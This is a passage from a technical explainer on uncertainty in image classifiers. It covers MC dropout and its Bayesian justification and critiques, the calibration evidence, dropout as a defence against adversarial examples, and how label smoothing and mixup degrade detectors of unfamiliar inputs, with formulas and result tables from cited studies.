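|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Photograph B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The two photographs get the same confidence and the same predictive entropy. But for A every mask gives about the same answer, while for B three masks favour "cat" and the fourth strongly favours "dog". Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, separate such cases with the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the passes:

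$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\bigl(p(x; m_s)\bigr).$$

The mutual information is about 0 for A and 0.41 for B. High entropy with low mutual information suggests that the image is ambiguous and more training data would not help, whereas high mutual information suggests that the training data do not determine how to classify the image.

Smith and Gal tested the distinction on images halfway between two handwritten digits. Some were made with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and looked like ambiguous digits. Others blended the pixels directly, as mixup does, and did not look like digits. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds, but mutual information was clearly higher for the pixel blends, which makes it a better score for flagging unfamiliar inputs, at least in this test.

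Averaging over masks also changes the confidence. An ordinary pass gives the geometric mean of the masks' predictions, at least in the one-hidden-layer case described earlier. If the four masks above were the only ones, an ordinary pass would give "cat" a probability of 0.70 for A and 0.76 for B, while MC dropout would give 0.70 for both. MC dropout therefore tends to lower confidence where the masks disagree. As with ensembles, this worsens calibration when the network is already underconfident.

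### The Bayesian interpretation

Averaging many thinned networks was already an old idea when Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave it a new justification. Like the variational learning described earlier, a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights $\omega$. Given training data $D$, it predicts by averaging over every setting in proportion to its posterior probability, meaning its probability after taking the data into account:

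$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega.$$

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani replace it with the simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ that dropout creates, in which each column of a weight matrix has either its trained values or zeros. The standard way to fit such an approximation is to minimise

$$-\int q(\omega) \log p(D \mid \omega)\, d\omega + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(\omega) \,\|\, p(\omega)\bigr),$$

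where $p(\omega)$ is the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. Ordinary dropout training approximately does this already. The random mask in each training step gives a one-sample estimate of the first term, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, plays the part of the second. On this view, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay already has an approximate Bayesian model, and each pass with a random mask is a sample from it.

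"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" describes an experiment in which a small network trained on handwritten digits classified a "1" as it was gradually rotated. The network's prediction changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. On some of the images it labelled 5, the probability of that class ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across 100 passes with dropout on, so a system could have asked a person for the label.

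Gal and Ghahramani also trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii and had them predict values far beyond the training period. The ordinary dropout network confidently predicted a senseless value. MC dropout's average prediction was also wrong, but its predictions varied widely between passes. This spread kept growing with distance from the training data in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, but levelled off with tanh units, whose output is bounded.

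### Does the spread measure lack of knowledge?

Osband (2016), in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, objected that the spread depends on the dropout rate and need not shrink as data accumulate. A model with one weight shows the problem. Suppose the model predicts the same number for every input, the $n$ observations average 1, and the noise and the prior on the weight both have variance 1. The exact posterior then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, which falls towards zero. With dropout, the trained weight is $n/(n+1)$, and each pass uses either that value or zero. At a rate $r$, the standard deviation across passes is

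$$\frac{n}{n+1}\sqrt{r(1-r)}.$$

At $r = 0.5$, the spread is 0.45 after 10 observations and 0.50 after 10,000, so it grows slightly with more data even though the model has far less left to learn.

A reinforcement-learning experiment by Gal and Ghahramani may show the same weakness. They trained a simulated agent to collect rewards and chose each of its actions with a single random pass, so that it would explore more where it was uncertain. The agent passed an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for a standard method of exploration. It stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attribute to continued sampling of random moves. If the spread had shrunk with experience, the agent should have sampled fewer of them. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer later argued in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many popular uncertainty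 methods are poorly suited to such step-by-step decisions. They proposed adding a fixed random network to each network in an ensemble, to supply uncertainty that does not come from the data.

Another objection concerns where the spread is large. Suppose the training data form two separate clusters. A good uncertainty estimate should be low within each cluster and higher in the gap. Foong (2019) and three co-authors prove that, in some simple cases, MC dropout in a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot do this while also fitting the data confidently. The reason is easiest to see when dropout acts only on the hidden units. For a single input $x$, the network's output is

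$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j m_j h_j(x), \qquad h_j(x) = \max(0, a_j x + b_j),$$

and because the masks are independent, its variance across passes is

$$r(1-r)\sum_j v_j^2\, h_j(x)^2.$$

Each $h_j(x)^2$ is flat at zero and then curves upward, so the sum never rises above the straight line joining its values at any two points. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is at most 0.01 everywhere between them. Deeper networks can exceed this limit, but training is not guaranteed to find weights that do.

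The Bayesian derivation also has an ill-defined objective, as *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes* points out, because the dropout distribution is singular relative to the true posterior. Dropout sets a weight to exactly zero with, say, probability one half, whereas a continuous posterior gives any single value a probability of zero. The distance measure between the two is then infinite, so minimising it is meaningless. The usual derivation avoids this by replacing each exact value with a very narrow bell curve. MC dropout can still work in practice, but the derivation gives weaker grounds for trusting the spread of its predictions.

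Smith and Gal mapped a digit classifier's uncertainty over an autoencoder's two-dimensional space of images. The estimates looked reasonable near the training digits, but further out there were "holes" where the network confidently classified nonsense images, including one it labelled a 2. Smith and Gal suggest that dropout's random masks sample only networks close to one solution, while other solutions that fit the data equally well would give different predictions in the holes. Pooling predictions from several separately trained dropout networks filled some of the holes.

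### Learning the dropout rate

One reply to Osband is to fit the dropout rate to the data. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, works this out for linear regression and proves that the best rate falls to zero as the number of observations grows. The spread then vanishes, as it should. In the one-weight model above, the chapter's objective gives a best rate of

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,n^2/(2(n+1))}},$$

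which leads to these standard deviations:

| Observations | Exact posterior | Dropout, $r = 0.5$ | Dropout, best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | below 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | below 0.000001 |

Fitting the dropout rate makes the spread shrink, but much too fast in this model. A weight that can only be zero or its trained value approximates a bell curve poorly, and the data soon rule out zero. A network with many units can represent uncertainty more finely, so this example shows a risk but does not predict how a large network will behave.

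Searching for the best rate by training many networks is slow. Concrete Dropout, proposed by Gal, Hron and Kendall in 2017, learns it during ordinary training. A mask that is either on or off gives no gradient with respect to $r$, so the method replaces it with a smooth version. It draws $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$d = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{r}{1-r} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

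where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $t$ is a small constant, and the unit's output is multiplied by $1 - d$. With $r = 0.2$ and $t = 0.1$, a draw of 0.9 gives $d \approx 1$, which removes the unit, and a draw of 0.7 gives $d \approx 0$, which keeps it. Because $d$ changes smoothly with $r$, training can adjust the rate along with the weights.

Learned dropout rates still have limitations. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, note that Concrete Dropout learns one rate per layer, whereas other Bayesian methods learn a separate variance for every weight. The training objective can also favour the wrong rate. In *Deep Insights*, at one assumed noise level, the objective favoured a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, even though the network without dropout predicted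 test data better. The mismatch disappeared with a thousand times more data, which suggests that the prior had too much influence when the dataset was smaller.

The uncertainty estimate may also depend less on the dropout rate in practice than Osband's argument suggests. When Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks on the carbon dioxide data with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the spreads of the predictions differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end. The trained weights can partly compensate for the rate. However, *Deep Insights* reports that smaller rates do reduce uncertainty in a network of fixed size, and a comparison of two similar rates on one small dataset is weak evidence against that.

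### Evidence on calibration

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), the best-known early comparison, tested MC dropout, ensembles, temperature scaling and several other methods on images, text and advertising data, while gradually making the test data less like the training data. Calibration got worse for every method as this shift grew. Ensembles of separately trained networks held up best on most measures, and about five networks were often enough. The holes in the digit map suggest that this is because separately trained networks can reach different solutions, while dropout masks only produce variations of one solution.

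In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) attribute much of MC dropout's poor calibration to badly chosen dropout rates. They used three search algorithms to choose the sizes and dropout rates of two hidden layers, and added an entropy term to the loss. The hidden layers classified image features from large pretrained networks, except in one task, where the inputs were tabular breast-cancer measurements. The table gives the ECE for each task.

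| Task and feature network | MC dropout | Entropy term only | Range over the three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart scans, DenseNet | 1.22% | 1.16% | 0.58–1.13% |
| Heart scans, ResNet-50 | 1.97% | 2.81% | 0.80–1.16% |
| Heart scans, VGG16 | 1.06% | 1.15% | 0.68–0.98% |
| Cats and dogs, DenseNet | 3.14% | 1.97% | 1.89–2.83% |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-50 | 1.48% | 1.80% | 1.25–1.43% |
| Cats and dogs, VGG16 | 1.00% | 0.72% | 0.68–1.10% |
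| Breast-cancer measurements | 1.95% | 1.38% | 0.49–0.90% |

The searches lowered ECE in 20 of 21 cases, while the entropy term alone raised it in three of seven. The printed formula for that term penalises uncertainty on right and wrong answers alike, which makes the increases less surprising. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the dropout rates, because the layer sizes changed too. For the ResNet-50 on heart scans, one search produced rates of 0.24 and 0.49 and another produced 0.15 and 0.12, yet both clearly improved on the starting point. Many of the gains are well under one percentage point, and the experiments include no ensemble or temperature-scaled network for comparison.

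MC dropout also improved calibration in a study of epilepsy diagnosis. In *DRU-Mixer*, Kamath, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect short abnormal discharges in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. When they tested it with ten random dropout passes instead of with dropout off, ECE fell from 3.9% to 3.3%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin fell from 75 to 27 percentage points. Three measures of uncertainty (entropy, variance and mutual information) each separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of about 89%. They did not report an AUROC for the network's ordinary confidence, so it is unknown whether MC dropout is better for rejecting errors.

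In this study, MC dropout improved calibration but lowered overall accuracy from 96.1% to 95.2%. The network found 82% of the discharges, up from 76%, but raised more false alarms. A clinic that fears missed discharges might accept this trade-off. Kamath and colleagues split the data by segment rather than by patient, so recordings from one person could appear in both the training and test sets, and calibration may be worse on new patients.

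Temperature scaling and related methods can also recalibrate MC dropout after training. In their review of this work, Xu and colleagues argue that recalibration cannot overcome the limits of the dropout distribution itself. They cite evidence that MC dropout's uncertainty tends to be too uniform, without rising in gaps between training points or far outside the training data. This finding conflicts with the growing spread in the carbon dioxide experiment, so the behaviour probably depends on the network and the task. A single temperature can correct an average error in confidence, but it cannot identify unfamiliar inputs that MC dropout failed to distinguish from familiar ones.

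Xu and colleagues therefore learn a mean and a variance for every weight in their own system, which covers chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesions. They add a training penalty for confident errors and uncertain correct answers, and after training they fit two temperatures for different regions of confidence and uncertainty. They report better uncertainty calibration on all three kinds of image. This supports correcting Bayesian estimates after training, but it is not a test of MC dropout.

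### Dropout under adversarial attack

If adversarial images lie far from ordinary ones, a good uncertainty estimate might detect them. Smith and Gal tested this idea on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a pretrained ResNet, added dropout before a new final layer, and ran each image through the network 20 times. The table shows how often each attack changed the predicted class, and how well MC dropout's uncertainty separated attacked images from natural and randomly distorted ones. The ordinary network had the same weights, with dropout turned off.

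| Attack | Success, ordinary | Success, MC dropout | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 52% | 56% | 43% | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 76% | 90% | 7% | 73% |
| Iterative with momentum | 74% | 92% | 5% | 66% |

An AUROC of 7% means that attacked images almost always had lower entropy than the others, so the network was more confident on them. Mutual information detected attacks better than chance, but not reliably. It also can't exceed the predictive entropy, so an attacker who makes the averaged prediction confident enough lowers both.

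Smith and Gal conclude, in agreement with earlier work, that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, although attacks still succeed. But in their own results, attacks succeeded more often against the dropout network, both at this attack budget and at twice that budget. Averaging over dropout masks also lowered this network's accuracy on normal images, which may have made its answers easier to change. Smith and Gal suspect that the drop in accuracy came from a high dropout rate on features trained for another task.

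Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, found no benefit from dropout with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 89.8% on clean images and 56.4% after FGSM changed pixels by up to 2 out of 255. They trained further networks with dropout and attacked them with the masks on and off at test time, and also added masks to a network trained without them. None of these versions was more robust. They suspect that dropout trains the network to give similar outputs under every mask, so an attacker would face nearly the same function each time.

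Their own method, stochastic activation pruning, also drops units at random but tends to keep those with large outputs. They reported that it improved robustness, but Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, recount that Athalye and colleagues soon broke seven of nine defences from the same 2018 conference, including stochastic activation pruning.

The difficulty with testing a random model is that an attack can fail because its gradients are noisy. A mask changes the gradient as well as the prediction, so a step computed under one mask may not help under the next. A stronger attacker averages the gradient over many masks before each step:

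$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + b \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \nabla_x L(x, y; m_s)\right).$$

Averaging gradients over 100 dropout masks cuts their noise to a tenth. Dhillon and colleagues estimated gradients this way in the experiments where they found no benefit from dropout.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) reported a more favourable result in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* when they kept dropout on at test time and chose its rate separately from the training rate. On handwritten digits, a training rate of 0.3 and a test rate of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 0.8 points but cut the success rate of a strong iterative attack from 100% to 13.9%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell to 43.3%, compared with 77.8% for stochastic activation pruning.

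Their attacker knew the weights and the dropout rates, and took gradients from randomly sampled sub-networks, as in dropout training. Wang and colleagues attribute the defence's success to the high variance of those gradients. But averaging over masks reduces that variance, so their result may largely be gradient masking. Because the network's answers are random, an attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 13.9% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time.

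Dropout has a clearer benefit as a regulariser within adversarial training. Training on PGD examples is slow, so some engineers use the one-step FGSM instead. Vivek and Babu show how this can fail by tracking the ratio of the loss on FGSM examples to the loss on clean images. The ratio rose above 1 early in training, as it should, but on handwritten digits it fell below 1 after about 2,000 steps. The network had overfitted to the attack and learned to make FGSM produce harmless changes, but remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

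Dropout in its usual place, after the fully connected layers near the output, did not noticeably help. Vivek and Babu put it after every non-linear layer, started at a high rate $r_0$, and lowered the rate steadily:

$$r_i = \max\left(0,\; r_0\left(1 - \frac{i}{c\,N}\right)\right),$$

where $i$ is the current step, $N$ is the total number of steps and $c$ is the share of training with dropout on. With $c = 0.5$, dropout ends halfway through. They report that the resulting networks withstood both one-step and multi-step attacks about as well as networks trained on multi-step examples, at much lower cost. The robustness came from the adversarial training, which dropout kept from failing. With normal training, the same dropout layers brought no significant improvement.

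A recent study outside image recognition also found that dropout had little effect. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) attacked networks that detect malicious internet traffic, varying depth, input features, type of unit and dropout across roughly 2,200 configurations. Training with a dropout rate of 0.5 barely changed the share of successful attacks, and the 95% confidence intervals with and without dropout overlapped heavily. Shallower networks, fewer input features and ReLU units all made a larger difference. The intervals appear to pool results over many attack strengths and feature sets, which widens them, so comparing matched pairs of networks might still reveal a small effect of dropout in either direction.

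## Detecting unfamiliar inputs after training with label smoothing or mixup

A classifier should also detect inputs that belong to none of its classes. Engineers often use a post-hoc detector for this, which computes a score from an already trained network and flags inputs that score low. Label smoothing and mixup can badly weaken detectors that rely on logits. Detectors that compare an input's internal features with those of the training images are weakened much less, and sometimes improve.

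### What the detectors measure

The simplest score is confidence, which ignores how high the logits are overall. The maximum-logit score keeps that information by using the largest logit itself, and the energy score is a smooth version of the same quantity:

$$S_{\text{max}} = \max_k z_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0 has a maximum logit of 3 and an energy of 3.17. Suppose an unfamiliar image gets logits of 1, −1 and −2. Its confidence is also 0.844, but its maximum logit is only 1 and its energy is 1.17, so either of these scores can separate the two images.

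Nearest-neighbour detectors (KNN) ignore the logits. They take the output $f$ of the second-to-last layer, known as the feature vector, and measure how far it is from the $k$-th closest feature vector $f_{(k)}$ in the training set:

$$S_{\text{KNN}} = -\lVert f - f_{(k)} \rVert$$

Activation-reshaping detectors alter the features before computing the logits, then usually calculate the energy score from those logits. ReAct caps unusually high activations, while ASH removes some activations and rescales the rest. In an ordinary network, average activations are fairly even across units for familiar images, but lower and more variable for unfamiliar ones. Capping high activations therefore tends to reduce the logits more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Other detectors, such as NNGuide, combine several kinds of information. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity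 to nearby training images.

### A more accurate network that detects less

Engineers often expect a more accurate classifier to be better at spotting unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) traces this expectation to earlier studies. Vaze and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on known classes tended to be better at recognising images of new ones. Galil and colleagues, in a separate study from the one on rejecting errors, found a similar link across many pretrained networks when they used confidence as the score. Both studies compared different architectures, so a larger or better-designed network could have improved both accuracy and detection.

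Torchvision, a widely used library of image networks, supplies two sets of trained weights for the same ResNet-50, so training recipes can be compared with the architecture held fixed. The old training recipe uses only simple changes to the images, such as cropping and flipping, while the new one adds label smoothing, mixup and several other techniques. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) found that the new recipe raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 80.9% but made most detectors of unfamiliar inputs much worse.

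| AUROC | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.0% | 72.8% |
| ASH | 84.0% | 53.5% |
| NNGuide | 86.7% | 65.8% |
| KNN | 80.6% | 79.9% |

The maximum-logit score lost 10 percentage points, ASH dropped almost to chance, and KNN lost less than a point. The maximum logit's FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images it accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, rose from 53% to 85%. Xiong and colleagues found the same general pattern of higher accuracy and worse detection in other torchvision networks, including vision transformers.

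To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 200 of the ImageNet classes, adding one technique at a time to the old recipe. Label smoothing and mixup each clearly lowered the AUROC of the maximum-logit score. Mixup alone lowered it from 87.0% to 84.0%, while accuracy rose from 86.4% to 86.9%. The full new recipe lowered it to 82.8% in a run of the same length, and they think label smoothing and mixup together account for most of that drop.

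The other techniques had little effect. Two of them, random erasing and TrivialAugment, change the images but not the labels. Random erasing blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen transformation, such as a change in brightness. The rest were longer training, a different weight decay, and averaging the network's weights over the course of training. With KNN, none of the techniques, including label smoothing and mixup, changed AUROC by more than about a point.

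### Why the largest logit separates less

Xiong and colleagues explain the loss with two propositions. The first is that a training step with label smoothing or mixup raises the largest logit less than a plain training step does.

For label smoothing, this is the same extra push that Xia and colleagues used to explain poor rejection of errors. It lowers the largest logit only when that logit belongs to the labelled class, so the proposition applies to images the network already classifies correctly. Late in training, these are nearly all of the training images.

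Mixup has a similar effect. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 both for a cat photograph and for a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog. The gradient on the cat logit is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$ for the photograph but $0.6 - 0.7 = -0.1$ for the blend, so the blend pushes the logit up only a quarter as hard.

Lower logits do not harm detection by themselves. If every image's largest logit fell by 3, or if every positive one fell by 40%, the ranking would stay the same. The second proposition concerns uneven losses. Let $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ be the largest logits of a familiar and an unfamiliar image under plain training, and let $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ be the shares of these logits that the new training removes. The familiar image then ranks at least as high as the unfamiliar one if

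$$(1-r_{\text{in}})\,s_{\text{in}} \ge (1-r_{\text{out}})\,s_{\text{out}},$$

which, after dividing by $1-r_{\text{out}}$, becomes

$$s_{\text{in}}\left(1 - \frac{r_{\text{in}}-r_{\text{out}}}{1-r_{\text{out}}}\right) \ge s_{\text{out}}.$$

If familiar images lose the larger share, the bracket is less than 1. A familiar image that scored only slightly higher than an unfamiliar one now scores lower, and no pair changes order in the other direction. AUROC therefore cannot rise, and it can fall further when the fraction in the bracket is larger.

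Here is a small example with three familiar and three unfamiliar images, which make nine pairs:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 20, 16, 12 | 14, 10, 8 | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| Both groups lose 40% | 12, 9.6, 7.2 | 8.4, 6, 4.8 | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| Familiar lose 40%, unfamiliar lose 20% | 12, 9.6, 7.2 | 11.2, 8, 6.4 | 6 of 9 | 67% |

In the last row, the fraction is $(0.4-0.2)/(1-0.2) = 0.25$. This affects the ranking in the same way as cutting the familiar images' logits by a quarter and leaving the unfamiliar images' logits unchanged.

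When Xiong and colleagues measured the losses on the 200-class task, familiar images did lose a larger share than unfamiliar ones under both label smoothing and mixup. Random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly changed the logits of either group. The propositions don't explain why familiar images lose more. One plausible reason is that training lowers the logits of images like the familiar ones directly and those of unfamiliar images only indirectly. The derivation above assumes that every image in a group loses the same share. Real losses vary, so the average shares indicate the direction of the change in AUROC better than its size.

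Results on rejecting errors can't show how a change in training affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs, because the same change can affect the two tasks differently, as Outlier Exposure did.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues tested a much wider range of training recipes. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and ran 21 detectors on each. The eight sets of unfamiliar images ranged from photographs of objects similar to the ImageNet classes, through textures and wildlife, to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate faults such as sensor failures. The table gives some results from the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets.

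| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.19% | 3.62% | 89.07% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 20.40% | 84.13% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 18.79% | 79.65% |
| RegMixup | 76.69% | 2.94% | 88.14% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 1.88% | 89.72% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 41.27% | 74.33% |

TorchVision 2 is the new torchvision recipe, which also includes CutMix. It produced the most accurate of the 56 networks, but only an adversarially trained network with 54.6% accuracy had a lower AUROC. The TorchVision 2 network has an ECE of 41 points. It is wrong on 19% of images, so overconfidence can account for at most 19 of those points. At least 22 must come from underconfidence, which mixup and label smoothing are both known to cause.

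AugMix, which does not change the labels, matched mixup's accuracy and slightly improved detection. This supports the view that soft labels make detection worse. But soft labels are not the only possible cause of poor detection. A network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which teaches it to give images of the same class similar features, had an accuracy of 77.4% and an AUROC of only 79.0%.

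Low ECE does not guarantee good detection either. A network trained with one recipe from timm, another library of image networks, had an ECE of 3.0%, slightly better than the baseline's, but an AUROC of 83.5%. Across all the networks, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was only −0.17, and most of that correlation came from the adversarially trained networks.

Detection AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the baseline's accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that accuracy the correlation was −0.08, and over the whole range it was 0.04. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, and suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they looked at different parts of the accuracy range.

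Most of the networks in the lower range were adversarially trained, which reduces accuracy and compresses the gaps between logits. The rise may therefore come from weaker adversarial training rather than from accuracy itself. Some accurate networks detect unfamiliar images badly, but a correlation of −0.08 is too weak for an engineer to predict which ones from their accuracy.

Krumpl and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each part of the experiment. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%, the choice of network alone for 10%, and the choice of detector alone for 7%. The interaction between network and detector accounted for another 21%, meaning that a detector could do well with one network and badly with another. The interaction's share rose to about a third when they left out the hardest test images, those most similar to the ImageNet classes.

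In an example from the supplement, the unfamiliar images are wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. The figures are FPR95 values, so lower is better.

| Detector | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 30.6% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| ReAct | 16.8% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 88.6% |

With the baseline network, ReAct accepts about half as many unfamiliar images as the maximum logit does, but with TorchVision 2 it accepts more. Someone who compared the detectors only on the baseline would therefore choose the wrong one for the newer network.

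Changes in the features help explain the reversal. In TorchVision 2, the average feature vector is about a third as long as in the baseline, and near-zero activations are roughly a hundred times as common. This largely changes the pattern of activations that ReAct relies on. Mixup and CutMix also shorten the feature vectors, though less. Detectors that use distances or broader statistics depend less on the size of individual activations. One of them, GRAM, compares correlations between features at several layers. Its average AUROC across the other recipes was only 1.7 points below its baseline result.

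A detector that works well on unfamiliar images may be useless for rejecting the network's errors. GRAM separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 89.7%, whether or not the network had classified the familiar ones correctly. But its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 50.0%, the same as guessing.

Confidence had the opposite strengths. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 84.8%, and unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%. But it separated unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of only 67.7%, because the network tends to assign low confidence to both. A system that has to detect both its mistakes and unfamiliar images may therefore need two scores.

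The 56 public networks differ in more than the technique each is named for, so comparing them can't isolate that technique's effect. AugMix trained for 180 passes over the data and some other recipes for 270, and the newest recipes change many things at once. Each recipe has only one network, so the comparison doesn't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training. Krumpl and colleagues tuned any adjustable detector settings on a set that included unfamiliar images, which an engineer may not have. They also checked four vision transformers, where higher accuracy again did not come with better detection, but four is a small sample.

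The runs by Xiong and colleagues change one technique at a time, but they use a smaller network and fewer classes. The two studies' results for mixup agree. The evidence on label smoothing alone comes mainly from the smaller runs, because the public recipes combine it with other techniques.

### Results that seem to disagree

Yun and colleagues, who introduced CutMix in 2019, reported that it greatly improved the detection of unfamiliar images. They trained PyramidNet-200 networks on CIFAR-100 and used confidence as the only score. They used seven test sets, five of photographs and two of random noise. They also tested Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image and leaves the label unchanged.

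| AUROC | Plain | Mixup | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (average of five sets) | 86.2% | 64.1% | 84.2% | 92.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 90.7% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 99.7% |
| Uniform noise | 89.2% | 0.8% | 35.6% | 99.8% |
| Average of all seven | 87.3% | 49.3% | 68.7% | 94.4% |

An AUROC of 0.8% means the mixup network was almost always more confident about uniform noise than about real CIFAR-100 images. The noise result lowers mixup's average a lot, but mixup also lost 22 points on the photographs, so its harm to confidence-based detection is consistent with the later studies.

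Nearly all of Cutout's large average loss comes from noise images. On photographs, it lost only two points, so its results conflict little with the finding that random erasing, a very similar technique, is harmless. A small change in the choice of test images can therefore make an augmentation look either harmless or very damaging.

The results for CutMix are harder to reconcile. It raised AUROC by six points on photographs in the 2019 study, but the ImageNet network trained with CutMix scored more than nine points below the baseline in the 2026 study. The two studies used different training data, networks, detectors and unfamiliar images. Averaging over 21 detectors can't fully explain the disagreement, because the maximum logit alone also did much worse with CutMix on ImageNet.

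Calibration results suggest that CutMix changed confidence by a moderate amount on CIFAR-100 but far too much on ImageNet. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Chun and colleagues, CutMix lowered PyramidNet-200's ECE, probably by reducing overconfidence. On ImageNet, the ECE was 18.8% with CutMix and 3.6% without it, probably because CutMix made the network heavily underconfident.

This doesn't prove why the rankings changed, since calibration and ranking do not always change together. Finding out would require training networks with and without CutMix on both datasets and scoring them all with the same detectors. Until then, the newer result is more relevant to ImageNet networks, while the older one shows that CutMix does not always harm detection.

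Another apparent conflict involves mixup. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, compared detectors on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup. These are the average AUROCs over six sets of unfamiliar images:

| Score | Plain | Mixup | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.1% | 84.4% | −3.6 |
| Energy | 88.7% | 73.4% | −15.3 |
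| KNN | 91.3% | 93.8% | +2.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.6% | 91.3% | +1.8 |

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from the average features of each class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Mixup improved detection with both this score and KNN, but worsened it with the scores based on logits. On photographs of house numbers, the energy score's performance fell from 85.4% to 55.4%, while KNN's rose from 93.5% to 96.0%.

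These results fit the finding of Xiong and colleagues that mixup harms detection mostly through its effect on the logits. The main disagreement is whether mixup makes the features slightly better or slightly worse for detection, which may depend on the dataset.

Mixup can still harm detectors that use features. The score fDBD, which uses an image's distance from the boundaries between classes, was among the most stable in the ImageNet comparison, but in the tests by Choi and colleagues, mixup lowered its AUROC from 76.3% to 20.5%. Even without mixup, its results were odd. Its AUROC was 88.9% on CIFAR-100 images but 57.3% on textures, which should be easier to detect because they look much less like CIFAR-10. The cause is unclear, but fDBD's stability on ImageNet did not carry over to this network.

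Choi and colleagues also propose a score that works better with mixup. Their network predicts a direction vector and a separate length for its output, and the score measures how far the length of the direction vector is from 1. A vector halfway between two class directions, such as (0.5, 0.5), has a length of about 0.71, so it counts as uncertain. Mixup trains the network to produce such in-between outputs for blended images. It raised this method's average AUROC from 85.0% to 90.3%, still below the 93.8% that KNN reached with mixup.

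### Repairing the last layer or changing the recipe

The logits degrade more than the features, so replacing the layer that computes the logits may be enough. AugDelete, a post-hoc repair by Xiong and colleagues, takes this approach. An engineer passes the training images through the network once, stores their feature vectors, and retrains only the last layer on them with one-hot labels and no mixup. AugDelete changes the logits themselves, whereas logit normalisation changes only the score.

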